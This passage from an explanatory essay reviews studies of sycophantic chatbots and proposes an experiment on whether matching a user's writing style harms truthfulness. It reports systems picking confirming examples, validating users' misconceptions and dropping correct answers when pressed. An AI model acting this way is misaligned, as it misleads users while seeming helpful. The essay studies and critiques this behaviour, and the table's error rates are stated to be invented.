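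Copied confidence could also grow over a conversation. A user who is fairly sure gets a confident answer, becomes surer, and writes the next message more firmly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related effect mathematically, in which a sycophantic system chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis, instead of drawing them from the world at large, and so makes the user more certain without saying anything false.

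Suppose a user gives a hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being true. It is false, and only half of all real examples fit it. If the system shows three that do, a user who takes them for a random sample will raise the probability to 1 / (1 + 0.5³), or 89 per cent. But the examples are no evidence for the hypothesis, because the system would have found three that fit whether or not it was true. Selecting examples this way breaks the rule against creating false impressions, but a system could do it in any style.

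### What makes users trust a chatbot

Matching a user's style might make a model's wrong answers more persuasive. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) offers a more general hypothesis, that the qualities that make AI systems useful also get past the checks people use to judge what others tell them. The experiments closest to this hypothesis vary either how friendly a chatbot is or how much it agrees.

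Derner and colleagues had 312 people ask either a friendly or a curt chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1, for directions to an embassy on a map, while another 158 followed written instructions. The friendly version scored 101.9 for satisfaction on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the curt one. About 76 per cent of people using the friendly version found the embassy, compared with 62 per cent of those using the curt one, and people with written instructions did best.

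The experiment could not test whether people would trust a chatbot that was wrong, because both chatbots described the same correct route. It also did not isolate the effect of tone. The friendly chatbot repeated instructions when people seemed confused, which may explain some of its users' success.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) varied how much chatbots agreed with their users. They had 24 novices look for faults in two machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot based on GPT-4.1 for each program. One chatbot validated the user's misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers intended the two to behave alike when users had no misconceptions.

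In one study, users over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4 per cent of interactions with an agreeable chatbot and 3 per cent of those with a corrective one. Users of the agreeable chatbot also did worse at the task and corrected fewer of their misconceptions. Yet participants rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and in interviews 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference. People can therefore fail to notice that a chatbot is confirming their mistakes. But the agreeable chatbot also gave worse advice, and neither chatbot matched its users' style, so the study does not show that matching a user's style makes bad advice more convincing.

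People may trust a more accurate assistant less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and two were told to be moderately or extremely agreeable. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9 per cent for the version told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent for the one with no instructions and 8.7 per cent for the one told to be extremely agreeable.

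The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version with no instructions. But they didn't rate either of the agreeable versions significantly more trustworthy than the one with no instructions.

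The gap between accuracy and trust is not very damning, because the researchers measured accuracy on factual questions, while participants discussed topics on which reasonable people disagree. Participants therefore had little chance to see which version was more accurate. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. Ratings of respect and satisfaction are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot has misled people.

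### An experiment on matching alone

No published study appears to vary only how closely a model matches a user's style and measure the effect on truthfulness. Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of matching from the effects of the styles themselves, which comparing a casual chatbot with a formal one cannot do. The error rates below are invented.

| | Casual reply | Formal reply |
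|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 14% | 9% |
| Formal user | 13% | 8% |

The error rate here is 5 percentage points higher for casual replies, whichever style the user writes in. But the average is 11 per cent whether the styles match (14 and 8) or not (9 and 13), so matching makes no difference. The warmth experiment compared reply styles but did not compare matched pairs with mismatched ones.

Researchers could build on the rewritten conversations of Doan and colleagues by writing every training reply in both a casual and a formal version, with the same facts and level of confidence and no added praise or empathy. They would train one copy of a model on replies in the user's own style and another on replies in a randomly assigned style, with equally many casual and formal replies for both copies. Only the first copy would be trained to match the user's style.

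Both copies would then answer factual questions worded casually and formally. Some questions would be neutral, some would state a false belief, and some would contain a false assumption. If the style-matching copy abandoned correct answers more often when users suggested wrong ones, matching users' style would have led it to match their beliefs. If both copies did so equally often, the concern about honesty would shift to other parts of training, such as rewards for validating users. Asking each question in confident and hesitant versions would show whether the style-matching copy had also learned to copy users' certainty.

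To test whether matching affects trust, researchers would need to ask people to write questions in their own words, then give them prepared answers, half of them wrong, in either a matching or a contrasting style. They would separately record how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones, because matching could make people more trusting in general without making them worse at telling the two apart. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the share of wrong answers accepted, they would need about 1,560 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, and more if each participant judged several.
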